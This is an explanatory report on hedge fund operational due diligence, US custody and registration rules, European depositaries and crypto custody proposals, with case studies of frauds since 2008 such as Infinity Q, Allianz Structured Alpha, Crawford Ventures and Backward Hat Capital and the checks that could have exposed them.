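Citco got its records of Fairfield Sentry's trades from Madoff, so its service could not have been higher than the second level in the table. The reviewer should ask the administrator which level applies to each type of asset, because one fund may have several. A typical hedge fund might get the fourth level for its shares and only the third for its loans.

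Some administrators put this in a regular *transparency report*. SBAI's *Administrator Transparency Reporting* (2017) recommends one every month if possible, showing which assets the administrator has verified, where their prices came from and who holds them. Investors should ask for gross amounts. If the manager of a $1 billion fund prices a $60 million asset and a $50 million liability itself, the net amount is 1% of the fund, but the manager's judgement affects positions worth 11%.

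SBAI notes that these reports cannot detect a fake track record, and that an administrator connected to the manager has a conflict of interest. When a fund invests through other funds, the reports also may not cover the underlying assets. For example, an administrator could have truthfully verified Fairfield Sigma's shares in Sentry without knowing what Sentry owned.

### Asking whoever holds the assets

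Calls to service providers establish whether each firm exists, works for the fund and does what the manager described. SBAI considers it a serious warning if the manager blocks these calls. But it is normal for an auditor to refuse to talk. Brown and colleagues found that most auditors, especially the Big Four accounting firms, would not discuss their audits even with the fund's permission. Some would not even confirm that the fund was a client, so the investigators could not prove that the audit report was genuine.

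To find out whether the assets exist, the reviewer needs *direct confirmation*, which means asking the bank, broker or clearing house what it holds, using contact details that the manager did not supply. Madoff himself recommended something similar after his arrest, saying, "You must do a third-party check."

A statement from the manager is much weaker evidence, because a fraudster would supply one almost as readily as an honest manager. Suppose 2% of funds have invented their assets. If every honest manager and 95% of the fraudsters can produce a convincing statement, seeing one reduces the chance of fraud only to 1.9%. Now suppose the broker's own answer matches the fund's records for 95% of honest funds but only 2% of the frauds, perhaps because those have an accomplice at the broker. The chance that a fund with a matching answer is a fraud is:

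(2% × 2%) ÷ (2% × 2% + 98% × 95%) = 0.04%

That is about 1 in 2,300. The rates are guesses, but the broker's answer will be far more informative as long as a fraudster finds it much harder to fake.

#### One confirmation from start to finish

A pension fund is considering a hedge fund that reports net assets of $320 million on June 30, of which $300 million is at one prime broker. The reviewer chooses June 30 after it has passed, so the manager cannot borrow assets to show on that date. The manager supplies the account number and written permission for the broker to answer the reviewer. The reviewer then finds the broker in a regulator's public register, calls its main number and asks who handles confirmations.

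The letter asks what the account held at the close of June 30. It leaves out the $300 million figure because a busy clerk might confirm it without checking. It also asks who owns the account, who can withdraw from it, how much the fund has borrowed, and whether anyone else has a claim on the assets. The broker replies directly to the reviewer, who calls the main number again to make sure the reply is genuine.

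| | Fund's records ($m) | Broker's reply ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 400 | 380 |
| Cash | 10 | 30 |
| Loan from the broker | −110 | −110 |
| Net assets | 300 | 300 |

The totals agree, but the shares and cash do not. The manager explains that the fund bought $20 million of shares on June 30 and had not yet paid for them, since US share trades normally settle on the next business day. This is plausible. If it is true, the broker's records for July 1 should show the extra shares and $20 million less cash, so the reviewer asks the broker for those records too.

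The remaining $20 million is in private loans. The reviewer has to confirm these separately, with the borrowers or with the bank that collects their payments.

This confirmation covers one account on one day and doesn't show money the fund owes elsewhere. It also would not have exposed Madoff, whose own firm was the broker. When the manager controls the firm holding the assets, the investor needs confirmation from a depository or clearing house that the manager doesn't control. If nobody can provide it, the investor should decline to invest.

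Some brokers won't answer a prospective investor even with the client's permission. The reviewer can then ask the administrator whether it receives positions straight from the broker, or ask for read-only access to the fund's account and log in from their own computer. Watching the manager log in is much less convincing, as Tucker's story about Madoff's screen suggests. Brown and colleagues report that the records of 10% of funds did not match outside evidence about their assets, and that the investigators could not verify the assets of another 8%.

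### References, the decision and monitoring

References help establish how a manager treats people, but the manager usually picks them, and a satisfied investor may know nothing about the assets. Madoff's clients could have said truthfully that he always paid on time. Former employees and former investors are more likely to mention problems. The reviewer should find some of them independently and ask why they left.

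The reviewer then writes down what the checks found, which claims remain unverified, and whether to invest. Among institutions with dedicated ODD teams in SBAI's survey, 32% gave the team a formal veto over investments and another 15% said it had one in practice. Where the team has no veto, the written record matters more because it shows who accepted a risk and why.

Investors monitor managers to check whether their original findings still hold. Only 7% of the surveyed allocators checked managers less than once a year. Between full reviews, investors can see from the administrator's reports whether the manager is pricing a growing share of the assets itself. It is also worth calling any service provider that the fund has replaced. In the 444 reports, 18% of funds with past legal or regulatory trouble had replaced a major provider within three years, compared with 7% of the others. Some were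 surely looking for better service, but a provider may also have left because it found something wrong.

### What these checks predict

Brown and colleagues combined the findings of each review into a single operational risk score. They started with fund characteristics that earlier research had linked to failure, such as small size, youth and poor returns. Then they chose the combination of due diligence findings that matched those characteristics most closely. The score rose mainly when a fund lacked a Big Four auditor, kept its own accounts or set its own prices, but misstatements also raised it.

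Funds with higher scores later had worse risk-adjusted returns and were more likely to fail. But the researchers counted a fund as failed when it stopped reporting to a database, which can happen without fraud. The failure test also did not adjust for size, and small funds are both less able to afford a Big Four auditor and more likely to close for lack of money. A high score is a reason to investigate a fund more closely, but not to reject every small fund. Cambridge Associates points out that a good mid-tier auditor may suit a small fund better.

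An investor can also use public filings to gauge a firm's risk of fraud, at almost no cost. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, estimated this risk from the past violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring arrangements that firms disclosed to the SEC. The riskiest 5% of firms accounted for 29% of fraud cases and more than 40% of the money lost. If 20 of 1,000 firms were frauds, an investor who avoided the riskiest 50 would avoid about six of them. The other 14 would be among the remaining 950, so an investor who uses this as a first filter still needs to call the custodian.

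Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that the model also predicted fraud cases discovered after the original study. However, it worked better for frauds by rogue employees than for firm-wide frauds, which allocators have most reason to fear.

### Whether investors act on what they find

Investors seem to commission reviews when they are already enthusiastic about a fund. In the 444 reports, the typical review appeared about three months after a fund's returns had peaked, when inflows were also near their highest. Because the reviews took weeks to complete, investors must have chosen these funds almost exactly when returns peaked.

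The reviews didn't noticeably discourage investors. Every report contained at least some warning, yet over the following year the reviewed funds attracted more than twice as much new money, relative to their size, as similar funds. A worse operational risk score did not reduce inflows. In a June 2009 draft, Brown and colleagues found limited evidence that managers who were more open attracted more money, but in the November version they emphasized that investors chased returns.

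This doesn't quite prove that investors ignored the reports, because each report went to a particular client, while the inflows came from all investors. If one client read a bad report and walked away while ten others invested without seeing it, the data would hardly show it. Still, investors as a group do seem to neglect this kind of information. Dimmock and Gerken, in *Finding Bernie Madoff*, an earlier version of their study, concluded that investors did not make full use of the public filings. Riskier firms did not compensate investors with better returns or lower fees.

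In a more recent survey of allocators, most of the ODD teams with a formal veto used it once a year or less. That might mean they raised problems early enough for colleagues to drop bad managers without a veto. But a sizeable minority of respondents reported too little time for a full review, or pressure to approve managers despite the risks they had found. According to SBAI's *Striking the Right Balance*, this can happen when the investment team has met a manager many times before ODD begins and nobody wants to waste the work. It recommends a short operational review at the start, before the team has done that work.

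### Practice since 2008 and the next fraud

Many hedge funds had outside checks before Madoff's arrest. Cassar and Gerakos studied hedge funds using reports from 2003 to 2007. In 84% of the funds, the manager had no role in setting the official NAV, and 60% relied entirely on outside services to price their holdings. But in 20% of the funds, the manager alone priced the holdings.

In 2014 the SEC's examination staff reported on advisers who chose hedge funds and other private funds for clients. Seward & Kissel's *OCIE Staff Issues Risk Alert Addressing Due Diligence Practices of Advisers* (2014) notes that these advisers were seeking more information than before, including funds' individual positions. The staff also found firms whose checks may have differed from those they described to clients, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Alternatives Due Diligence* (2014). The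 same problem had appeared at Fairfield.

Independent administrators have also become more common, especially in private equity and real assets such as property and infrastructure. Cambridge Associates found that 87% of the managers it reviewed used an outside administrator in 2025, up from 65% in 2018. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older hedge fund figures, and they don't show what level of service the administrators provided.

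These changes address Madoff's methods fairly well, but new fraudsters know about the changes too. A fraudster who expects investors to ask for an independent administrator can hire one and give it false information, or move the money into assets that are hard to confirm. Reviewers who check only that the administrator exists could miss either scheme.

They also have more subjects to cover, including cybersecurity and managers' use of AI. In 2025, 80% of Cambridge Associates' managers reported using AI, but only 49% had a formal policy on it. Those risks are real, but most dedicated ODD teams have fewer than five people, so time spent reading an AI policy leaves less time for checks such as calling the bank.

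SBAI finds that the same operational failures, including weak cash controls, keep hurting investors, so dropping the old checks would be a mistake. It suggests that allocators study each new fund failure and ask whether their own process would have caught it. They can also check a fund that hasn't failed by listing its largest assets and noting who, apart from the manager, has confirmed that each one exists.

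## What the law on custody and adviser registration now requires

US law requires some of the checks that careful allocators make, but only for some managers. The main requirements come from the SEC's *custody rule*, which covers registered advisers who hold clients' assets or have the power to take them.

When the SEC first adopted the custody rule in 1962, every adviser with custody of clients' assets had to hire an independent accountant for an annual surprise examination of them. In 2003 the SEC dropped this requirement for accounts whose statements came directly from a qualified custodian, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Adviser Custody Rule And Related Forms*. Madoff's firm registered as an adviser in 2006. It was also a registered broker, and therefore a qualified custodian, and it sent out the statements itself, so on paper it could comply without any outsider looking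 at the assets.

### The custody rule since 2010

A year after Madoff's arrest, the SEC brought back the surprise examination and added stricter duties for advisers who act as their own custodian. The changes took effect in March 2010.

A qualified custodian, usually a bank or a registered broker, must now hold most client money and securities. The adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter. Before the change, an adviser could send the statements itself if an independent accountant carried out surprise examinations, as Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers* explains.

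In a surprise examination, the accountant picks the date, varies it from year to year, and confirms the holdings with the custodian and clients. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. The SEC exempted many advisers from this examination because their only form of custody is the power to deduct their fees.

A hedge fund's adviser can choose an annual audit of the fund instead. According to Pillsbury's *Amendments to Custody Rule*, the auditor must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, and the fund needs another audit when it closes. Investors must generally receive the accounts within 120 days of the end of the fund's year. If they do, the custodian need not send them quarterly statements. A manager who starts inventing assets in January may therefore have 16 months before audited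 accounts for that year are due.

The duties are stricter when the adviser or an affiliate holds the assets. According to Katten (2010), an accountant that the PCAOB regularly inspects must then carry out the surprise examination, and the adviser also needs a report on the custodian's internal controls. For that report, the accountant must reconcile clients' assets with the records of a custodian outside the adviser's group, which for listed US shares is normally DTC. Otherwise, the accountant would be relying on confirmation from a firm the adviser controls. The adviser can avoid the surprise examination if an affiliate holds the assets and operates independently of the adviser.

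### Madoff under the current rule

| Requirement | Madoff's arrangement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified custodian | His firm was a registered broker | He passes |
| Quarterly statements from the custodian | His firm sent false ones | He passes |
| Surprise examination by any accountant | Friehling could have signed the report | He probably passes |
| Annual audit of a fund | Large firms audited the feeders, using Madoff's records | He passes |
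| Inspected accountant and outside reconciliation | His firm's holdings at DTC were tiny | He probably fails |

Only the last requirement would have seriously threatened Madoff. An accountant who compared House 17's 8.55 million AT&T shares with the 4,378 at DTC could have seen the problem without knowing anything about options.

Madoff's firm registered in August 2006. Under the current rule, it would have needed an internal control report within six months. Its first surprise examination would have been due within six months of that report, a deadline described in Snell & Wilmer's *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule* (2010). Both checks would have been due by about August 2007, about 16 months before Madoff's arrest.

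These checks would have worked only if the accountant had obtained the records directly from DTC. In 1992, SEC examiners accepted copies from Madoff instead. The choice of date matters less, because his firm also owned hardly any of the Treasury bills he claimed to hold in place of shares on December 31.

Fairfield would have had an easier time under these rules, because Madoff's firm was not its affiliate and so looked like an outside custodian. An investor who reads that a fund uses an "unaffiliated qualified custodian" should still ask whether that custodian also makes the investment decisions.

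### Who has to register

The custody rule would not have applied to Madoff before he registered. Until 2011, an adviser could generally stay unregistered if it had fewer than 15 clients, did not present itself to the public as an adviser and did not manage a mutual fund. A whole fund usually counted as one client, so a manager could run 14 hedge funds worth billions of dollars and still be exempt. This helps explain why Madoff told SEC examiners that he had four clients, and later "closer to 15".

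The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished this exemption, and most affected advisers had to register by March 30, 2012. The main thresholds now depend on assets and the type of client.

| Adviser | Position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Only private funds, under $150 million managed in the US | Exempt, but files part of Form ADV |
| Only private funds, $150 million or more | Must register with the SEC |
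| Only venture capital funds | Exempt at any size, but files part of Form ADV |
| One family's own investment office | Outside the law on advisers |
| Separate accounts, under $100 million | Usually registers with a state instead |
| Separate accounts, $110 million or more | Must register with the SEC |

Between $100 million and $110 million, an adviser with separate accounts can usually choose. Foreign advisers have further exemptions.

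In deciding whether an adviser must register, the law counts a fund's assets before subtracting its debts. A fund with $80 million from investors and another $80 million borrowed from its broker has $160 million, so its adviser must register. An adviser running a $100 million fund without borrowing doesn't have to, and if it doesn't register, the SEC's custody rule doesn't apply. Federal law might not require that fund to have an audit, a qualified custodian or an administrator, so an investor who wants them has to insist that the fund's documents require them.

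### Form ADV and Form PF

Form ADV is public and free to search. For each private fund, the adviser must name the auditor, prime broker, custodian and administrator. It must also state whether the auditor's reports were unqualified, meaning free of reservations about the accounts, and what share of the assets was valued by someone unrelated to the adviser. If the adviser reports 0% while the fund's marketing praises independent valuation, investors have reason to ask why. Exempt advisers to private funds answer many of the same questions.

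Advisers fill in their own registration forms, and the SEC grants registration without confirming that the assets exist. In early 2008 Madoff's firm reported on its form less than a quarter of the money shown on its clients' statements. Advisers may not claim that registration amounts to government approval. The SEC examines only a minority of registered advisers each year.

Form PF collects information about private funds' size, borrowing and risks, mainly so that regulators can watch for threats to the financial system. Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds must file it. Those with $1.5 billion or more in hedge funds file quarterly, and since December 2023 they have also had to report certain emergencies within 72 hours, such as a loss of 20% in ten business days at a fund with $500 million or more.

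The SEC and the CFTC agreed in 2024 to ask for more detail on Form PF. In September 2025 they postponed the change for the third time, to October 1, 2026. The delay made little difference to investors, who can't see the filings.

### Evidence that registration changes behavior

Advisers who register voluntarily may already be more honest, so comparing them with unregistered advisers would show little about the effect of registration. Changes in the law allow a better test. The SEC required most hedge fund advisers to register by February 2006, a federal court struck down that rule that June, and Dodd-Frank later restored the requirement for larger firms.

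Honigsberg compared funds affected by such changes with unaffected funds to separate the rule's effect from a general change in markets. As an invented example, suppose the affected funds reported 55 small losses for every 100 small gains before a change and 65 afterward, while the figure for other funds rose from 55 to 58. The rule's estimated effect would be an increase of seven, since three of the ten additional losses would probably have been reported anyway.

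The fall in misreporting that Honigsberg found seems to have come partly from better governance, as some funds hired an auditor or switched to a new one. Cassar and Gerakos, however, found that a well-regarded auditor made no measurable difference to smoothing. Having a proper audit may matter much more than the auditor's reputation.

Dimmock and Gerken found that the local SEC office's experience mattered. Since the form was the same everywhere, this suggests that supervision had an effect as well as disclosure. Both studies mostly measure small distortions, such as reporting a 0.1% loss as a gain. They give good reason to think that registration makes managers report returns somewhat more honestly, but they can't show how often it stops a manager from inventing the whole portfolio, because such cases are too rare.

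### What the rules cost

The law firm O'Melveny argued in June 2009 that the SEC's custody proposals went too far, would impose significant costs and would not fix the existing rule's shortcomings, according to Mondaq. The SEC relaxed some of them in the final rule, for instance by exempting advisers who only deduct fees.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that advisers it interviewed had paid between $3,500 and $31,000 for a surprise examination. Internal control reports cost between $25,000 and $500,000. An adviser that manages $100 million and charges 1% earns $1 million a year, so the most expensive of those examinations would cost about 3% of its revenue, and a $500,000 control report would cost half. These costs give a small adviser a strong reason to use an outside custodian, which is also safer for its clients.

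### The European depositary

The European Union relies more on a single independent firm. Since 2013, its rules have generally required a hedge fund with an EU manager to appoint a *depositary*, typically a bank, which cannot be the manager. The depositary holds the fund's securities, monitors its cash and checks that the fund calculates its NAV properly.

If the depositary or a firm it delegates to loses a security, the depositary must normally replace it or pay its value. The depositary avoids this liability only if an outside event caused the loss and it could not reasonably have avoided the consequences. Citco, by contrast, had a waiver from Fairfield Sentry that protected it. A bank that could owe investors billions of dollars has a much stronger reason to check that its sub-custodian actually holds the securities.

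The protection is weaker for private loans and property, which a depositary can't hold in the same way. The depositary must verify that the fund owns them, but it isn't automatically required to replace them if they are lost. US managers who sell their funds privately to European investors can often avoid appointing a full depositary, so an investor should ask whether the fund has one and what it is liable for.

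### Rules that failed or lapsed

In August 2023 the SEC adopted new rules for private fund advisers, including a requirement that registered advisers have each of their private funds audited every year. A federal appeals court struck down all the rules in June 2024, ruling that the SEC had exceeded its powers. A registered hedge fund adviser can therefore still choose surprise examinations instead of an audit.

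Earlier that year, the SEC (2023) had proposed replacing the custody rule with a broader *safeguarding rule*. The present rule covers "funds and securities", so it is unclear whether it applies to some crypto assets. The proposal would have covered all client assets. Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, warned that customers of failed crypto platforms had often had to make claims in bankruptcy court, and said that advisers could not rely on crypto platforms as qualified custodians.

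Atwood (2023) reports in *Comment period reopened on proposal to enhance advisers' protection of crypto* that the SEC reopened comments on the proposal that August because of the new audit requirement. According to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*, most commenters agreed with the SEC's direction but thought the proposal was too broad. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

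The existing custody rule still applies to crypto to some extent. *SEC Custody Rule Creates Crypto Compliance Conundrum* (Browder, Littman and Passalacqua, 2024) cites the SEC's charges against Galois Capital, a hedge fund adviser, as part of an aggressive campaign against the crypto industry. The SEC found that Galois had kept assets on trading platforms that were not qualified custodians, including FTX. The fund's investments were real, but it lost about half its assets when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

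### Crypto custody and the 2026 proposal

Under new leadership, the SEC has tried to widen the choice of custodians. In a 2025 letter, its staff said they would not object if advisers treated certain state-chartered trust companies as banks that could hold crypto, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Provides Important Custody-Related Regulatory Relief for Registered Investment Advisers* explains. Commissioner Hester Peirce welcomed clarity in a "regulatory gray zone", while Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw sharply criticized the letter, according to Morgan Lewis' *Crypto Custody Breakthrough* (2025).

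On October 1, 2026, the SEC proposed a rule that would let state trust companies act as custodians and, in limited circumstances, let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) gives as one reason that custodians may not support a new crypto asset until many months after its launch. Comments are open until December 7, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*.

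Whoever knows a crypto asset's *private key*, a secret code, can transfer the asset, usually irreversibly. Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a critical account by a blogger who owns bitcoin, describes the conditions for an adviser that wants to hold clients' keys. The adviser must:

- determine in writing, at the start and every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available
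- have two people authorize each transaction
- keep each client's assets at separate blockchain addresses
- obtain an internal control report from an outside accountant
- send quarterly statements that give the client's address

The last condition would let clients look up the address on the public blockchain and see the balance without asking the adviser, a check that Madoff's clients never had. But a dishonest adviser could show several clients the same address, or show one that belongs to a stranger. The accountant would have to compare all the clients' addresses and make the adviser prove control of each, perhaps by moving a small amount on request.

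The SEC acknowledges that a qualified custodian makes theft less likely. It considered giving clients part of the key, so that the adviser could not move assets alone, but worried that clients might lose their part and that waiting for their approval would slow trading. Losing part of the key is a serious concern because the assets can be lost permanently, but slower trading matters much less to a client whose main fear is theft.

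The SEC estimates that self-custody would cost each adviser about $434,000 a year. An adviser charging a 1% fee would need about $43 million of clients' crypto to cover that. The SEC estimates that the whole proposal would cost roughly $4 billion over ten years. It could not estimate the dollar value of the main benefit, easier access to crypto.

The proposal also goes beyond crypto. *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to let advisers trade for clients without triggering the heavier custody duties. This seems reasonable where an independent custodian releases cash only in exchange for securities, because the adviser can't simply withdraw the money.

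In November 2026, the SEC adopted rules that class more advisers as "small entities", according to Law360's *SEC Classifies More Funds, Advisers As 'Small Entities'*. The January proposal would have raised the limit from $25 million to $1 billion, according to Proskauer. The classification determines whose interests the SEC must consider when it analyzes the effects of future rules. It doesn't change the registration threshold, so a private fund adviser with $500 million still has to register and obey the custody rule.

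## Fund frauds since 2008 and the checks they passed or avoided

Since Madoff's arrest, some dishonest managers have registered with the SEC, hired auditors and administrators, and deceived all three. Others have raised hundreds of millions of dollars from people who didn't ask for such checks, or who accepted a crude imitation of them.

The frauds also differ in whether the assets existed. Suppose a fund lists a $10 million loan to a shipping company. If the manager made the loan up, a call to the company will expose him. But if the loan is real and the company is nearly bankrupt, the company will truthfully confirm that it owes $10 million, although a buyer might pay only $4 million for the loan. Confirming assets with the borrower or custodian is therefore a much better way to catch invented assets than false values.

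### Infinity Q and the edited pricing model

Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York firm that James Velissaris founded in 2014, ran a mutual fund for the public and a hedge fund for institutions. The firm was registered with the SEC and had an outside auditor and a large administrator. Its Form ADV stated that someone unrelated to the firm valued all of the hedge fund's assets. In 2019 a due diligence consultant recorded much the same claim for a client, who then invested. By September 2020 Velissaris had overvalued the two funds by more than $1 billion, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022).

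The funds owned many *variance swaps*, which are private contracts with banks. Their payout depends on how much a share index moves, and they have no public price. Infinity Q told investors that a Bloomberg service valued the swaps independently, but Velissaris chose the valuation model, entered each contract's terms and selected the volatility estimate. For some contracts he could also edit the model's code.

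One swap counted price movements only on days when an index of large European companies stood between about 2,653 and 4,168. A wider range makes such a swap more valuable because more days count. Velissaris typed "-2650" into the code, which reduced the lower limit to roughly zero, while the ordinary screen still showed 2,650. The administrator took its prices directly from Bloomberg, which is normally a good safeguard, and so received the false prices.

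In September 2020 the auditor also asked an outside expert to revalue a swap that the mutual fund valued at more than $22 million. Velissaris altered the document that set out the swap's terms and had his staff replace the original with the altered version. The expert worked from the false terms and reached a value similar to the fund's. When the auditor later noticed that Velissaris had replaced other documents too and asked him why, he said he had wanted to upload the final versions. The auditor could have asked the bank on the other side of each contract for its own copy of the terms.

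Later valuations, and the banks' own figures, show how large the differences were:

| | Infinity Q's figure | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| One US share index swap, mid-2020 | $15.8 million | $72,000 (the bank's value) |
| The swap the auditor chose, August 2020 | over $22 million | $4.6 million |
| Mutual fund's net assets, March 2020 | $1,052 million | $635 million |
| Hedge fund's total assets, March 2020 | $894 million | $377 million |

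Someone who put $100,000 into the mutual fund at the end of March 2020 received shares backed by about $60,000 of assets. Investors who left at the inflated price took out more than their share, at the expense of those who stayed. The false record also attracted new money. The mutual fund reported a gain of 8.95% for the first quarter of 2020, when its benchmark lost 8.98%, and its reported assets grew from $770 million to $1.8 billion that year.

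SEC staff began asking questions in May 2020, and Velissaris gave them altered policies and minutes of meetings that never took place. The staff found the edited code only after getting read-only access to the funds' portfolios at the pricing service, and they told the firm's lawyers in February 2021. Other evidence had been available earlier. The two funds sometimes gave different values to identical contracts, and according to *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, some values could be right only if volatility were negative, which is impossible.

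CIO reports that Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022 and received a 15-year prison sentence the following April. A judge later held him responsible for paying the two funds more than $126 million, according to Law360's *USA v. VELISSARIS*. Pension funds in Ohio and Texas were among the investors who lost money.

### Hidden risks at Allianz and hidden losses at Prophecy

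A US unit of the German insurer Allianz ran the Structured Alpha funds, which combined ordinary investments with a complicated options strategy. About 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, invested around $11 billion and paid more than $550 million in fees.

The options were real, but the managers misled clients about how much they could lose. City AM's *Allianz told to pay $6bn after SEC charges three execs with fraud* describes how the managers altered a report on what a market crash would do to the funds, changing a loss of 42.1505489755747% to 4.1505489755747% by deleting one digit. A client with $100 million invested would have expected to lose about $4 million in such a crash instead of $42 million. The 13 decimal places probably helped the deception, since they made the figure look like untouched computer output.

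Clients may also have relied on Allianz to supervise its own staff. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its indictment of the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, that he and others exaggerated this oversight and misdescribed how they protected the funds against losses. The deception lasted from 2014 until markets fell in March 2020. Five of the funds lost 49% to 97% in the first quarter of 2020, according to The Wealth Advisor.

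The Allianz unit agreed to plead guilty in 2022. It also agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's charges and, together with its parent, over $5 billion in restitution (FX News Group, *Allianz Global Investors to pay over $1 billion to resolve SEC charges*). Few fraud victims can recover their money from a company as rich as Allianz. Tournant pleaded guilty to investment adviser fraud in June 2024, and the SEC later barred him from the industry (Knab, 2025, *SEC bars former AllianzGI Structured Alpha CIO Gregoire Tournant*).

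A custodian would have confirmed that the funds owned their options. To discover the danger, a client would have needed either the list of positions and its own estimate of their losses in a crash, or a risk report directly from the system that produced it.

Prophecy Asset Management told investors that it spread their money among many outside traders, who put up their own cash to cover the first losses. According to the SEC, most of the money went to one trader, who lost heavily, and the firm used false documents and sham transactions to hide this from its auditor. Prophecy's former president, John Hughes, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in November 2023. Prosecutors put investors' losses at $294 million. An investor who asked the brokers how much each trader controlled, and how much cash the trader had posted, would probably have found the problem.

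### Forged confirmations at Peregrine and Crawford

Peregrine Financial was an Iowa futures broker, so it held customers' money instead of managing a fund. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole from customers for almost 20 years and forged bank statements to hide it. The National Futures Association wrote to the bank to confirm the balances, but it used a postal address that Wasendorf had supplied and controlled, and he sent back forged replies.

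In 2012 the association began using an electronic system that sent such requests directly to the bank. Wasendorf confessed that July, as the new system was about to expose him. An account that supposedly held more than $220 million contained about $5 million. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Ten years later, an adviser made much the same mistake by email. The brothers Akshay and Dev Kamboj wanted to start a currency fund, Crawford Ventures, with Evan Katz, a New York fundraiser. They claimed to have earned almost 70% a year in earlier accounts and supplied a list of 793 trades at a Swiss broker, with profits of $11.8 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) compares the list with the broker's records:

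| Trades on the list | Claimed profit | Broker's records |
|---|---|---|
| 695 | over $6.9 million | The account did not exist yet |
| 81 | $3.8 million | No matching trades |
| 17 | almost $1 million | Real trades that made $86.73 |

The brothers also left out at least 20 real trades that lost money. Two hedge fund data services relied on figures the fund sent them. One ranked the invented record first in the world, and the other gave it eight awards.

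As proof, the brothers supplied audit reports in the name of a real Australian firm. An investment adviser emailed the audit partner, at an address the fund had provided, to ask whether the firm had produced the report. The brothers controlled that address, and the adviser received a reply saying that it had. Clients of the adviser and its affiliates put in more than $9 million of the roughly $16 million that Crawford raised.

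Two other investors were more careful. One asked for the auditor to join a call with a lawyer, and Akshay Kamboj told Katz to stop pursuing that investor. The other emailed both the address it had been given and the one on the audit firm's own website, and insisted on a video call. Akshay then told the real auditor that the investor's email contained malware, and the brothers cancelled the call. Neither put in any money.

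Investors put money into Crawford's fund because of a fraudulent trading record. The fund did trade with real money at a prime broker, which would have confirmed its assets. It lost about 40% in four months in late 2023, and investors lost about $4.1 million.

The brothers did not defend the SEC's case, and a court ordered each to pay about $741,000, as Bloomberg Tax's *Brothers to Each Pay SEC $741,000 in Securities Fraud Suit* (2025) reports. Katz settled separately. He says the brothers hid the forgery from him, and the SEC alleged the same in its complaint against them. But according to Opalesque, he had failed to take reasonable steps to verify the record. In June 2026 the SEC refused to undo his settlement.

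### Backward Hat Capital

Backward Hat Capital, an Indianapolis firm, told investors that its "AI-driven" currency-trading strategy had never earned less than 6% in a month. Federal agents arrested its founders, Phillip Williams and Devin Johnson, on November 18, 2026. Prosecutors allege that the two had raised more than $600 million from over 2,000 people since 2022, while the SEC puts the total at $560 million, according to Gioino (2026), in *Let's do 9.91*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

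According to the criminal complaint, Williams chose the returns by text message. In May 2026 an employee suggested 10.01% for the "aggressive" fund. Williams asked for the previous month's return, learned it was 9.51%, and answered, "Let's do 9.91 bumped it up a bit."

Even the supposed minimum return was extraordinary. With compounding, 6% a month comes to:

1.06¹² − 1 = 101% a year

A return of 9.91% a month compounds to 211% a year. Two months at the minimum would have earned more than Madoff reported in most years. A $246 million fund growing by 6% a month would reach $5.64 trillion, the size of the whole hedge fund industry, in a little over 14 years. A trader who could double money every year would not need to recruit 2,000 investors, because the trader could borrow from a bank and keep nearly all the profit.

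The SEC alleges that the funds did little or no currency trading. More than $250 million went to earlier investors and more than $220 million to the founders and their companies. The SEC estimates that Williams took over $147 million and Johnson over $45 million, some of which funded Johnson's gambling. About $350 million of the total arrived in the last year, from October 2025, and none of it reached the crypto account where the trading supposedly began.

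Investors who wanted reassurance received an "Independent Financial Audit". It reported that one fund held $246 million on July 31, 2025, a figure supposedly verified from bank statements. The SEC says the fund's bank account held $1.00 that day. By the SEC's figures, Backward Hat had raised only about $210 million across all its funds by then, so the $246 million must have included profits that did not exist.

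Joseph Anderson, who allegedly wrote the reports, ran a training and consulting firm in Denver. He was not an accountant, and his firm did not do audits. He was also Williams's business partner in Droplight, a company that sponsored racing cars. According to the SEC, about $2.5 million of investors' money went to Anderson and $31 million to Droplight.

An investor could have discovered much of this for free. State registers list licensed accountants, and a search for Anderson's other companies should have turned up Williams. The marketing materials also mentioned Williams's Series 7, a licence to sell securities, which the SEC says he had not held since 2020. FINRA's public database shows who is currently registered. But at least five of the investors were clients of Williams, who had worked as an investment adviser until January 2025, and they may have thought they already knew enough about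 him.

By the summer of 2026 investors were waiting for withdrawals. Williams blamed changes in international requirements, new arrangements with prime brokers and, in mid-November, an identity-checking company. On October 9 the firm and its related accounts held about $500,000. That month Backward Hat told an undercover tax agent who asked about investing that it was still accepting new investors. The SEC has since obtained a freeze on the firm's assets, according to Inside INdiana Business' *SEC freezes assets of Backward Hat Capital, co-founders* (2026).

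### Goliath, BG Wealth and Argent

Goliath Ventures, a Florida firm, guaranteed investors' capital and promised returns of 3% to 10% a month from crypto "liquidity pools", where traders pay fees to the people who supply the assets. The SEC alleges that it raised at least $425 million from more than 1,300 people and put none of it into such pools (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses crypto firm founder of running $425 million Ponzi scheme*). Payments stopped in November 2025, and the founder blamed an audit by another firm. He pleaded guilty in June 2026 to wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, but the SEC's case is still undecided. Deposits in these pools appear on a public blockchain, so an investor could have asked Goliath for the addresses and for proof that it controlled them.

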